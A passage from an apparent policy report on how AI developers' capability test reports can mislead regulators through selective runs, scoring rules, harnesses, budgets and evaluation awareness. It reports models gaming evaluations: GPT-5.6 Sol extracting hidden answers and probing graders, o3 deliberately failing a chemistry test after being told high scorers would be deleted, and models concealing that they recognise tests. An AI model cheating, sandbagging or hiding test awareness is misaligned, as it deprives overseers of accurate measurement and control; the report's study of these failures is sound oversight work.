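Developers have some good reasons to keep the answers private. Disclosing a sudden shift of computing power to internal research could alert a competitor to a new project and prompt it to speed up its own. Details of the monitoring could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish only summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts, though they accept that a company may still fear what a regulator will think of its practices.

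Outside experts can also check some of the answers. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. A written description of the monitoring would probably not have revealed them.

But even complete answers to these questions could leave out a model like OpenAI's prototype. Charnock and colleagues cover models that do important work for the developer, such as writing training code or evaluating other models. Kwon and Casper likewise separate internal use from development. A prototype still in testing might fall outside both definitions, and OpenAI was still testing its prototype when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

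## How can a test report mislead without a false statement?

A developer can send every document on time, write nothing false and still mislead a regulator about what its model can do. Heron's developer did this by publishing the 35 per cent score and leaving out the 57.5 per cent score.

A test report can mislead through selective reporting, where a developer chooses which tests, runs, model versions or scoring rules to disclose and so gives a different picture from the full record. Some developers may do this deliberately, while others may just be leaving out results to save space. An official who sees only the finished report usually can't tell which was the reason.

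### Tests that never appear

A developer decides which of its tests to write about. Even for the risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires it to assess, it has considerable freedom to choose the tests. Heron's team could run three sets of cyber puzzles and describe only the set on which the model did worst.

Outsiders would spot such choices more easily if all developers reported the same tests. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, compiled the published results of seven leading models from 2025. Almost all the developers reported scores on well-known tests of general ability in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The report also listed nine tests of safety and responsible behaviour, including one of hacking ability and one of whether a model resists harmful requests. Most of the scores on these nine were missing, and only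 Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of them.

Stanford HAI notes that the companies run internal safety evaluations but rarely disclose them in a form that outsiders can compare. A blank for a given test may therefore mean that the company never ran it, ran a similar test of its own, or ran it and disliked the result.

What a report omits also depends on the habits of the company that wrote it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found that 498 had a model card, the equivalent of a system card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. The number of safety terms in a card depended mainly on which company wrote it, and the model's popularity explained less than 1 per cent of the variation.

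Counting terms is a crude measure, because a card can mention biological weapons without describing any test. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections contained only general warnings, such as a statement that the model may produce harmful content. But the pattern still matters for interpreting a gap, because if a company never writes about cyber tests, readers can learn little about a model from their absence in its card.

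### The version tested

Heron's system card also did not mention that the cyber score came from an older checkpoint. A real case from April 2025 shows how much two versions can differ. Meta had entered its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors to vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. Meta entered a different version from the one it released to the public. The entered version was customised to appeal to human voters, according to a statement by the site's operators that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog.

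Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the variant's name, which gave attentive readers a clue. The site's operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they added the public version to the site. The site is now called Arena, and its rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, now require a developer to confirm in writing that the version it submits before release is identical to the one it intends to publish. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking.

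Although a developer wants the highest score on a popularity ranking, it usually wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. It is therefore tempted to test an early checkpoint or a version that refuses more requests.

### Picking among runs

A model's score also varies between identical runs of a test. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each dangerous task. The developer's test has 50 tasks, and the alarm threshold in the developer's safety framework is a score of 15 per cent.

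The model solves ten of the 50 tasks on average, which is well above the threshold. It falls below the threshold only if it solves seven or fewer, because eight out of 50 is already 16 per cent. This happens by chance in about 19 per cent of runs. A developer that runs the test once and reports the result honestly will therefore miss the danger about one time in five.

Now suppose the developer runs the whole test ten times and may choose which run to report. The chance that all ten runs raise the alarm is 0.81 to the tenth power, or about 12 per cent. In the other 88 per cent of cases, the developer has at least one reassuring result to publish.

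| Number of independent runs | Chance that at least one falls below the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 34% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 88% |

The lowest of the ten scores would typically be around 12 per cent. The developer could then truthfully state in a system card that "in our test the model solved 12 per cent of the tasks, below our threshold of 15 per cent". If the developer instead pooled all ten runs, the chance of a result below the threshold would be well under 1 per cent.

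This can happen without anyone planning it. A team may look for a software fault whenever a run gives a worryingly high score, find some minor problem, and run the test again. If the team examines low scores less carefully, it will tend to stop at the first reassuring one. With the numbers above, that takes about five runs on average.

The 88 per cent depends on the runs being independent. If the model always solves the same ten tasks and always fails the other 40, every run gives 20 per cent and the developer has no higher score to pick. Real models probably fall between these two cases. Heron failed nine puzzles on its first attempt but solved them on a later one, so luck played some part in its score. A developer can add more variation by changing the checkpoint or the instructions between runs, which gives it a wider range of scores to choose from.

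### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Researchers have measured the effect of such picking on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by popularity rather than safety. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data from two million comparisons and 243 models. They found that the site had let some companies test several private variants of a model at once without publishing all the scores. In the weeks before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main site and 16 more on a separate ranking for models that handle images.

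Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer gains from extra entries by submitting two identical copies of one model without telling the site that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, a gap wide enough on the ranking to fit four models from other companies or teams. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had been serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

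The gap between the identical copies was smaller than the margin of error on either score. That supports the argument, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from chance alone. How much this benefit grows with more entries is less certain, because *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the simulated gain at about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The paper acknowledges that several of its authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site.

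Arena replied that every developer may test several variants before release. It also argued that any advantage from luck disappears quickly, because visitors keep voting on the chosen model after its release. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The site's operators had also emphasised that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Willison, a programmer, objected that this policy still let companies enter dozens of models, publish the best and quietly withdraw the others.

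Arena's argument about fresh votes is a good one, provided the released model is the one visitors voted on, because new votes gradually replace a lucky score with an accurate one. But a system card has no similar correction. Once Heron's developer has published the lowest of its ten runs, that number stays unless somebody else runs the test.

### One set of runs, three results

A developer that reports every run still has to decide what counts as a success. In METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, this decision changed the result more than twentyfold.

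METR measures a model's "time horizon" by giving the model a set of software tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person would need, and calculating the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the set contained more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the automated checks tested for. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

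| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The lowest figure puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. If a safety framework set its threshold at a 40-hour week, the model would be below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two.

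None of the three rules is simply correct. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the reader wants to know whether the model can do the work as instructed. But a model that breaks into a hidden file has shown some skill, which would matter to an official worried about hacking. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the range became so wide.

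METR published all three numbers and said it considered none of them robust. A developer with the same transcripts could have published only the 11.3-hour figure and correctly described it as the result of the standard method. Even a reader who knew the scoring rule might not have guessed how much the figure depended on it.

METR, an outside evaluator, still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied.

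OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. The two organisations understood the review as a check for confidential information, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Human baselines and thresholds

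Many safety frameworks compare a model with people, so the result also depends on which people are chosen. Suppose Heron's framework treats the model as high risk if it beats "skilled humans" at the cyber puzzles, a description that fits both computer science students and professional penetration testers. The company could recruit students, give them two hours per puzzle and find that they solve 30 per cent. Heron, at 35 per cent, would be high risk. If the company recruited penetration testers and gave them two days, they might solve 60 per cent, and Heron would not be rated high risk.

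The time horizon also depends on a human baseline. If the people who set the times had all worked half as fast, every task would count as twice as long, and the model's horizon would double even though its answers had not changed.

A developer can also change the conclusion by raising the alarm threshold. In the earlier example, the model that truly solves 20 per cent of the tasks had a 19 per cent chance of passing a single run with the threshold at 15 per cent. With the threshold at 25 per cent, its chance rises to 81 per cent. Raising the threshold by ten points therefore helps the developer almost as much as picking from ten runs, and the developer can disclose the new threshold in the system card.

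The date on which a company sets a threshold matters as much as the threshold itself, because a company that has already seen the score can always put the threshold on the convenient side of it. Scoring rules have the same problem. Yet companies sometimes have good reasons to revise either one late. They may find that the tasks are faulty, or that the model cheated in a way nobody foresaw. An official can judge the reason only if the company reports the change, the original threshold or rule, and how the model would have done under it.

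### Why silence can give a developer away

A developer can leave out whatever looks bad, which seems to give it all the advantages. Economists have studied the same problem among companies selling shares and goods, and one of their best-known results is more encouraging. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has lower lifetime costs. A sensible customer would wonder about the charts the salesman didn't bring.

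Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that such suspicion can force sellers to disclose everything. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains the argument with student grades spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will assume that a silent student has the average of the rest, 2.9. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by disclosing. Once they do, the average of the silent students falls to 2.45, so those above 2.45 disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the student with the lowest possible grade has nothing to gain from disclosure.

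By this argument, if everyone knows an AI developer has run a test, refusing to publish the score is a bad sign. Officials should then assume the worst, so a developer with a mediocre score would rather publish it.

People are often less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had volunteers play a game in which one player held private information and could reveal it or stay silent, and the other had to guess it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they repeatedly learned how their guesses had turned out. A regulator gets little such feedback, because it reads only a few system cards a year and seldom finds out what a missing result would have been.

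### When nobody knows whether a test took place

Unravelling also fails, even with a perfectly sceptical official, if the developer might not have run the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gives one explanation for why managers withhold information that would not harm their business if released, which is that investors can't be sure a manager has it. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one who has no news. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* makes the same point about sellers. Buyers would be wrong to assume the worst about a silent seller, who may have nothing to disclose.

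A simple example shows how much this protects developers. Suppose a safety test gives a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer and every score is equally likely. The official knows how likely it is that a developer has run the test, but a developer that hasn't run it cannot prove that it hasn't.

Developers with scores above some cut-off will publish, and those below it will stay silent. The official's best guess about a silent developer is an average over two groups: those that never tested, whose models would score 50 on average, and those with a score below the cut-off. A developer exactly at the cut-off must do equally well either way, so the cut-off has to equal the official's guess. Write *q* for the chance that a developer has tested and *T* for the cut-off as a share of the scale. The condition is then

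*T* = [(1 − *q*)/2 + *qT*²/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qT*],

and its solution is *T* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Results it withholds | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | The worst 41% | 29% |
| 90% | The worst 24% | 68% |
| 99% | The worst 9% | 90% |
| 100% | None | None |

If each developer has a 50 per cent chance of testing, one with a score of 20 stays silent, and the official treats its model as if it had scored 41. His estimate is reasonable because most silent developers have no result to hide. As testing becomes more common, he grows more suspicious of silence and fewer developers benefit from it. But even when 99 per cent of them test, those with the worst 9 per cent of results still benefit from staying silent, because the official can't be sure that they tested.

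An official can therefore learn a good deal just by establishing that a test took place. The Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess cyber risk, so an official would have reason to be suspicious if one of them published nothing about it. Silence about a risk is much harder to interpret when developers decide for themselves whether to assess it.

An official who knows that a test took place may still not know how many times it was run. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes models in which the amount of evidence a sender has can vary, and in some of them the sender can reveal any part of it. Unravelling fails in these models when the sender cannot prove that it has no more evidence. A developer that reports only the lowest score from ten runs is in this position. The official expects a score and the report contains one, so he sees no omission that would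 make him suspicious.

A report can similarly hide how old a result is. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models senders who have accurate observations of something that keeps changing and can pay to certify how recent those observations are. Senders with fresh observations pay, while those with sufficiently stale ones stay silent. By this reasoning, an official who finds no date or version number beside Heron's score should suspect that it came from an old checkpoint.

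### Truthful reports

All these results assume that whatever a developer discloses is true. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye (1986) makes this assumption explicit for his model, in which managers can make announcements that others can verify. Smith suggests that an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit might keep disclosures truthful.

Without that assumption, the argument fails at its first step. A student with a grade of 2.0 who can safely claim 4.0 has no reason to stay silent. Every student would claim 4.0, so the employer would ignore the claims and learn nothing from silence either. A regulator that can't punish or detect false scores is in the same position. It can draw conclusions from a missing result only if it can enforce honesty about the published ones.

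The theory also leaves out some reasons for candour. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict, perhaps to build a reputation for openness or to avoid lawsuits. AI developers are sometimes candid too, as OpenAI was in its report on the Hugging Face attack.

### Security and brevity

Developers would object that they leave things out for good reasons, such as keeping attack methods from criminals and test details from competitors. METR values developers' ability to share technical details with outside evaluators in confidence. Length is also a reasonable concern, since Heron's cyber test alone produced 400 transcripts and few people would read a system card that included them.

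Economic theory accounts for such reasons by adding a cost of disclosure. In the simplest version, which Smith attributes to Jovanovic and Verrecchia, every developer has tested, everyone knows it, and disclosure costs each developer the same amount. Suppose that cost is equivalent to ten points on the scale from 0 to 100. Developers with a score below 20 then stay silent, because the official assumes that silent developers average 10, and publishing would leave them with less than 10 after the cost. Although the cost is real, the silent developers are still the ones with the worst results, because disclosure is worth the cost for everyone else.

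This changes if disclosure harms some companies more than others. A developer with an excellent score may stay silent because its test reveals something unusually sensitive, and an official would be wrong to hold that silence against it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) allows for such differences and shows that the harm from disclosure prevents full disclosure only if it is large enough to outweigh the benefit. An official who hears that a fact was omitted for security can therefore ask how much harm disclosing it would do.

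Publishing a working exploit could do serious harm, but publishing the number of runs, the date of the checkpoint or the score under a second scoring rule usually does little, and each takes a line to report. If Heron's developer fears that publishing the higher score would attract hackers, it can send the score to the AI Office in confidence.

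## How much does a test result depend on the tester's effort?

A model's test score depends partly on how well the testers elicited its abilities. On one well-known test, a change of software raised a model's score by 37 percentage points. A developer could therefore publish every run, name the checkpoint and give the score under each scoring rule, and still report a score far below what the model can do.

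### What testers can change

The wording of the prompt is the easiest thing to change. If testers tell Heron to list the programs running on the target computer before attacking, it may avoid wasting an hour on a dead end. But a prompt that works for one model can fail with another. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured a different ability and found that questions chosen to bring out that ability in one model could leave another performing near chance.

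A better harness helps because it can let a model run code to check whether its first idea was wrong, and can keep a record of earlier steps so the model doesn't have to repeat them.

The computing budget limits how long the model can work. Testers usually count it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A run that reaches the limit counts as a failure even if the model was one step from the answer.

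Further training helps when a model has relevant knowledge but rarely uses it well. Heron's developer could train it on a few hundred solved puzzles and then test it on different ones. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that elicitation can overstate a model's ability if testers train and test it on the same tasks, just as practising on the exam paper can inflate a student's mark.

Testers can also remove refusals, since a refused task normally counts as a failed one. The Frontier Model Forum lists checking for refusals as a good practice. But a model without refusals may differ in other ways. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5 acted deceptively in 28 per cent of trials, compared with 2.5 per cent for the normal version (*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*). Testers can use such a version to find out what a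 model can do, but it may give a false picture of how the released model will behave.

An outside tester with an ordinary account can rewrite prompts, build a harness and pay for more tokens and attempts, up to the developer's request limits. Training the model further or removing its refusals usually requires the developer's help, unless the developer has published the model's weights. The developer also knows which memory features it trained the model to use, while an outsider may have to find this out by trial and error.

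### Repeated attempts

Suppose Heron has a 5 per cent chance of solving a difficult puzzle each time it tries. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95 to the tenth power, or 60 per cent, so it succeeds at least once in ten tries 40 per cent of the time. In 50 tries, it succeeds at least once 92 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the success rate per try. A tester who allows one try would report that Heron nearly always fails, even though an attacker who allows 50 would nearly always get a solution.

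The formula holds only if the tries are independent and each has the same chance of success. If Heron always solves five puzzles out of 100 and never solves the other 95, it scores 5 per cent whether it gets one try at each puzzle or 50. Models also tend to repeat themselves. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers per run, but stopped a run once three answers in a row were essentially the same.

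One attempt can also make another more likely to succeed, in which case 92 per cent may be too low. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that used the progress another model had already made against the same target.

An attacker also has to recognise a success. Somebody who breaks into a network knows that he is in, but somebody who asks for a chemical procedure 50 times may not know which of the answers works, if any. If he picks one at random, his chance of a correct answer is still 5 per cent.

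McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, measured how much it helps a model to know whether its answers are correct. In half their runs they told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other half they only confirmed that they had saved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, further answers raised the success rate by 25 points with feedback and by nine points without it. On four other tests, feedback added only two to four points to the gain. A run without feedback still counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the tests.

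Failed attempts can also alert a defender, who may block the attacker long before the fiftieth try. Many hacking tests have no defender, and RAND recommends adding one.

### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares the number of moves the model needs with the number people need. The games show the effect of a harness unusually clearly, though they don't measure any dangerous ability. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the organisation behind the games published the model's results with two harnesses. Its best score was 62.7 per cent with one and 99.9 per cent with the other.

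ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a condensed version, which is called compaction.

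OpenAI had explained in July why these features matter. It found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that switching on both features raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut the number of tokens it wrote to about a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in finding fault with a test on which its model did badly, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation.

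| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The two headline scores come from different settings, so they don't isolate the effect of the harness. With both harnesses set to "high", the gap is 45 points. Astra did far better on the adapter with reasoning switched off than on the Standard harness at full effort.

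ARC Prize spent less on the run that scored 99.9 per cent ($18,817) than on the one that scored 62.7 per cent ($26,098). A regulator therefore can't judge the quality of a test from its cost, since a tester with an unsuitable harness can spend more and still uncover less of what a model can do.

The Standard score is the right one for comparing Astra with another company's model, because every model faces the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that any software developer can call the features the adapter uses, so the adapter score is the better guide to what a customer could do with Astra. News reports, including TNW's, confused the two by comparing Astra's adapter score of 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8 per cent. The fair comparison is with Astra's Standard score of 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large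 improvement.

A provider's own harness may not be the best one for its model. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that let Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, clear every level, up from a score of 30.2 per cent.

If the games had tested hacking ability, a developer with the same two results could have published the lower one and defended that choice by saying the Standard harness treats all companies equally.

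### Computing budgets in hacking tests

Budgets have a similar effect on tests of dangerous abilities. UK AISI and Irregular, a security company, gave models much larger token budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of the institute's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In the institute's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, which could put it above a risk threshold.

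A follow-up, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, estimated the length of hacking task, measured in hours of human work, at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For the strongest models, this was roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a safety framework set its threshold at one working day, the same model would pass when tested with the smaller budget but fail with the larger one.

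The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set took 12 hours when AISI described it in an earlier report. But other evidence also suggests that results depend on the tester's effort. "The Last Ones", the institute's simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do it.

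Low token limits can also make progress look slower than it is. UK AISI had estimated, using a limit of 2.5 million tokens, that the length of tasks models can manage doubles every 4.7 months. With a limit of 50 million, the trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

More computing doesn't raise scores much on every test. When McFadyen and colleagues increased the computing budget more than 600-fold on HealthBench, a test of medical reasoning, the score rose by 0.3 points. UK AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens for models from every period it examined. On the hacking puzzles, though,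 all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those results were minimum estimates of what the models could do.

A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost UK AISI about $10 on average. At that price, Heron's 400 attempts would cost about $4,000, very little for a company that trains frontier models.

### What ordinary users could do

A developer may object that such tests overstate the danger. Few criminals could train Heron further, customers get the version that refuses, and an amateur may give up after three attempts. A score from experts with unlimited tokens is the wrong evidence for how much the model would help an amateur.

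UK AISI accepts the principle. When the concern is an inexperienced attacker, it suggests that testers write prompts as such a person would, or take them from recorded conversations with inexperienced users. McFadyen and colleagues similarly treat results from small budgets as evidence about attackers with few resources, and results from large budgets as evidence about well-funded ones.

The gap between amateurs and experts is narrowing. RAND found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can write and run attack scripts on demand, and that chatbots can help a novice install it. Once one skilled person has built a good harness, anyone can copy it. As tokens get cheaper, amateurs will also be able to afford budgets that only experts use now.

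The objection also doesn't apply when the feared harm comes from a model acting on its own. So a developer that tests only under ordinary conditions should say so, and should not use the result to rule out harm by a skilled group or by the model itself.

### Models that recognise a test

More effort by testers helps only if the model also tries. A model with evaluation awareness recognises that it is being tested and may then behave better than in ordinary use or deliberately do badly.

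Many models can recognise tests. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would correctly pick out the test between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did best in its family. The experiment didn't measure whether models consider this unprompted or act on it.

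Models don't always disclose that they recognise a test. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 per cent and 11 per cent. Testers who search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested may therefore miss most cases. The figures don't prove that Opus 4.6 was hiding anything, since a model may be able to recognise a test without considering, during the test, whether it is one.

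In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research investigated whether awareness of being tested changes AI models' behaviour. They used 26 kinds of test to look for covert actions, such as lying, secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. Special training reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks. Part of the improvement may therefore be due to the models' awareness of being tested.

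Later results are mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that bias fell in almost all models when researchers told them they were being tested. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues on models with published weights, in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers.

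Apollo Research withdrew its claim that GPT-5 deceived less often when it recognised a test of its honesty or ethics. GPT-5 recognised such tests in about 14 per cent of trials. A closer analysis found that the pattern came from differences between the tests, and that within most individual tests, recognition and deception were not significantly linked.

Evaluation awareness can prevent a test from producing any finding. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often.

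### A chemistry test that o3 failed on purpose

Most of these experiments concern how models behave, and there is less evidence that a model will hide an ability. The best-known case comes from the same collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research. The researchers gave o3 a chemistry test and a note saying that they would delete models with high scores. O'Brien recounts that in one run, o3 worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing set.

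*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports results from a test of this kind, in which the researchers told the model that it was taking a test and that a score above a certain level would block its release. A version of o3 from late in its capabilities training misbehaved in 1.7 per cent of trials. The released version misbehaved in 10.8 per cent, even though it had since been through safety training.

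In a second version of the test, a score below the same level would block the release, so the model had no reason to fail. Reasoning about being tested became more common during training only in the version that rewarded failure. This suggests the model was responding to the incentive, although its motive is less clear. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the model was at least partly motivated by concern about its release or the loss of its abilities. It may also have taken the warning as a hint that its user wanted a low score.

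An ordinary hacking test contains no such warning. During this training, the share of trials in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent on the alignment tests, but it never made such a remark on OpenAI's internal tests of difficult engineering work. On both kinds of test, it came to reason more about how testers would grade its work.

Sandbagging at a rate like o3's would also lower a score only modestly. If Heron deliberately failed a random 10.8 per cent of its attempts, a true score of 39 per cent would appear as 35 per cent. The distortion would be greater if it failed only the most dangerous puzzles. On present evidence, though, a poor harness or a small budget can lower a score far more than sandbagging at this rate.

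A developer could also deliberately make a model fail a test. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes earlier experiments by van der Weij and colleagues showing that models can do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one group of researchers trained some of five models to underperform on tests, and a second group tried to identify which ones. A dishonest developer could use the same method to deceive a regulator, though nobody in these experiments was trying to do so.

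### Four causes of the same score

Heron's 35 per cent could be too low for four quite different reasons.

| Cause | What happened | What the developer knew |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of effort | The team used a simple harness and stopped after two days | That it could have tried harder |
| Honest error | A fault in the harness cut off the output of Heron's tools | Nothing, until somebody found the fault |
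| Deliberate weakness | A manager chose a budget too small for the harder puzzles in order to stay below the threshold | That the score was too low |
| Underperformance by the model | Heron recognised the test and gave wrong answers on purpose | Perhaps nothing |

The system card would contain the same true sentence in each case, but a regulator would want to respond differently. It could ask for more work if the tester had made too little effort, or for a fix if the tester had made an honest error. Deliberately weak testing might justify a penalty. If the model itself held back, more tokens and attempts might not help.

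Honest errors are common enough that a low score alone is poor evidence of bad faith. OpenAI says its models have done surprisingly badly on more than one public test, including ARC-AGI-3, because someone else's harness had dropped their reasoning. A careless reader can also misinterpret the result of a sound test. Claude Mythos Preview failed UK AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems, but AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching them.

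Whether a test is weak through lack of effort or by design depends on what the developer knew. A team that sets a limit of 2 million tokens to save money has made a modest effort. If it then sees Heron's success rate still climbing at the limit and tells the regulator that 35 per cent is the most the model can do, it is knowingly understating the model's ability.

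## How can a regulator detect selective reporting?

Selective reporting is easier to detect than weak testing because the missing result exists on a server, or at least somebody saw it. A regulator can look for it in the developer's documents and internal records, and can ask the people who worked on the tests. The documents are the easiest to get but usually reveal the least.

A developer that wants to hide what its model can do has three main ways to defeat such checks. It can skip the test, run it outside the system that logs its tests, or publish a summary that is true but contains almost no information.

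### The STREAM checklist

An official who has only the system card can check it against a fixed list of what it should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a list, with 28 criteria in six groups, for question sets that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

| Group | Examples of what the report should state |
|---|---|
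| Threat relevance | The threat in question, the scores that would be reassuring or alarming, a sample question |
| Construction and scoring | The number of questions, who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, the testers' methods |
| Performance | The average or best score, the margin of error, the number of runs |
| Baseline | How well people did on the same test, and who they were |
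| Interpretation | The conclusion, the results that would have changed it, the time staff had to consider them before release |

A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. McCaslin and colleagues expect that the list would be easy to extend to cyber tests. Heron's system card would then score poorly, since its one sentence leaves out most of these details.

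The list makes omissions harder to hide. A developer that ran a test ten times and has to fill in the number of runs must write "ten", leave a visible blank or lie. It can keep dangerous details out of the public report without losing points if it shows them to an independent body and that body confirms in the report what it saw.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can still earn full marks. It also applies only to the tests that a report describes. If Heron's developer left out the cyber puzzles, its report would lose no points.

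### The o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports

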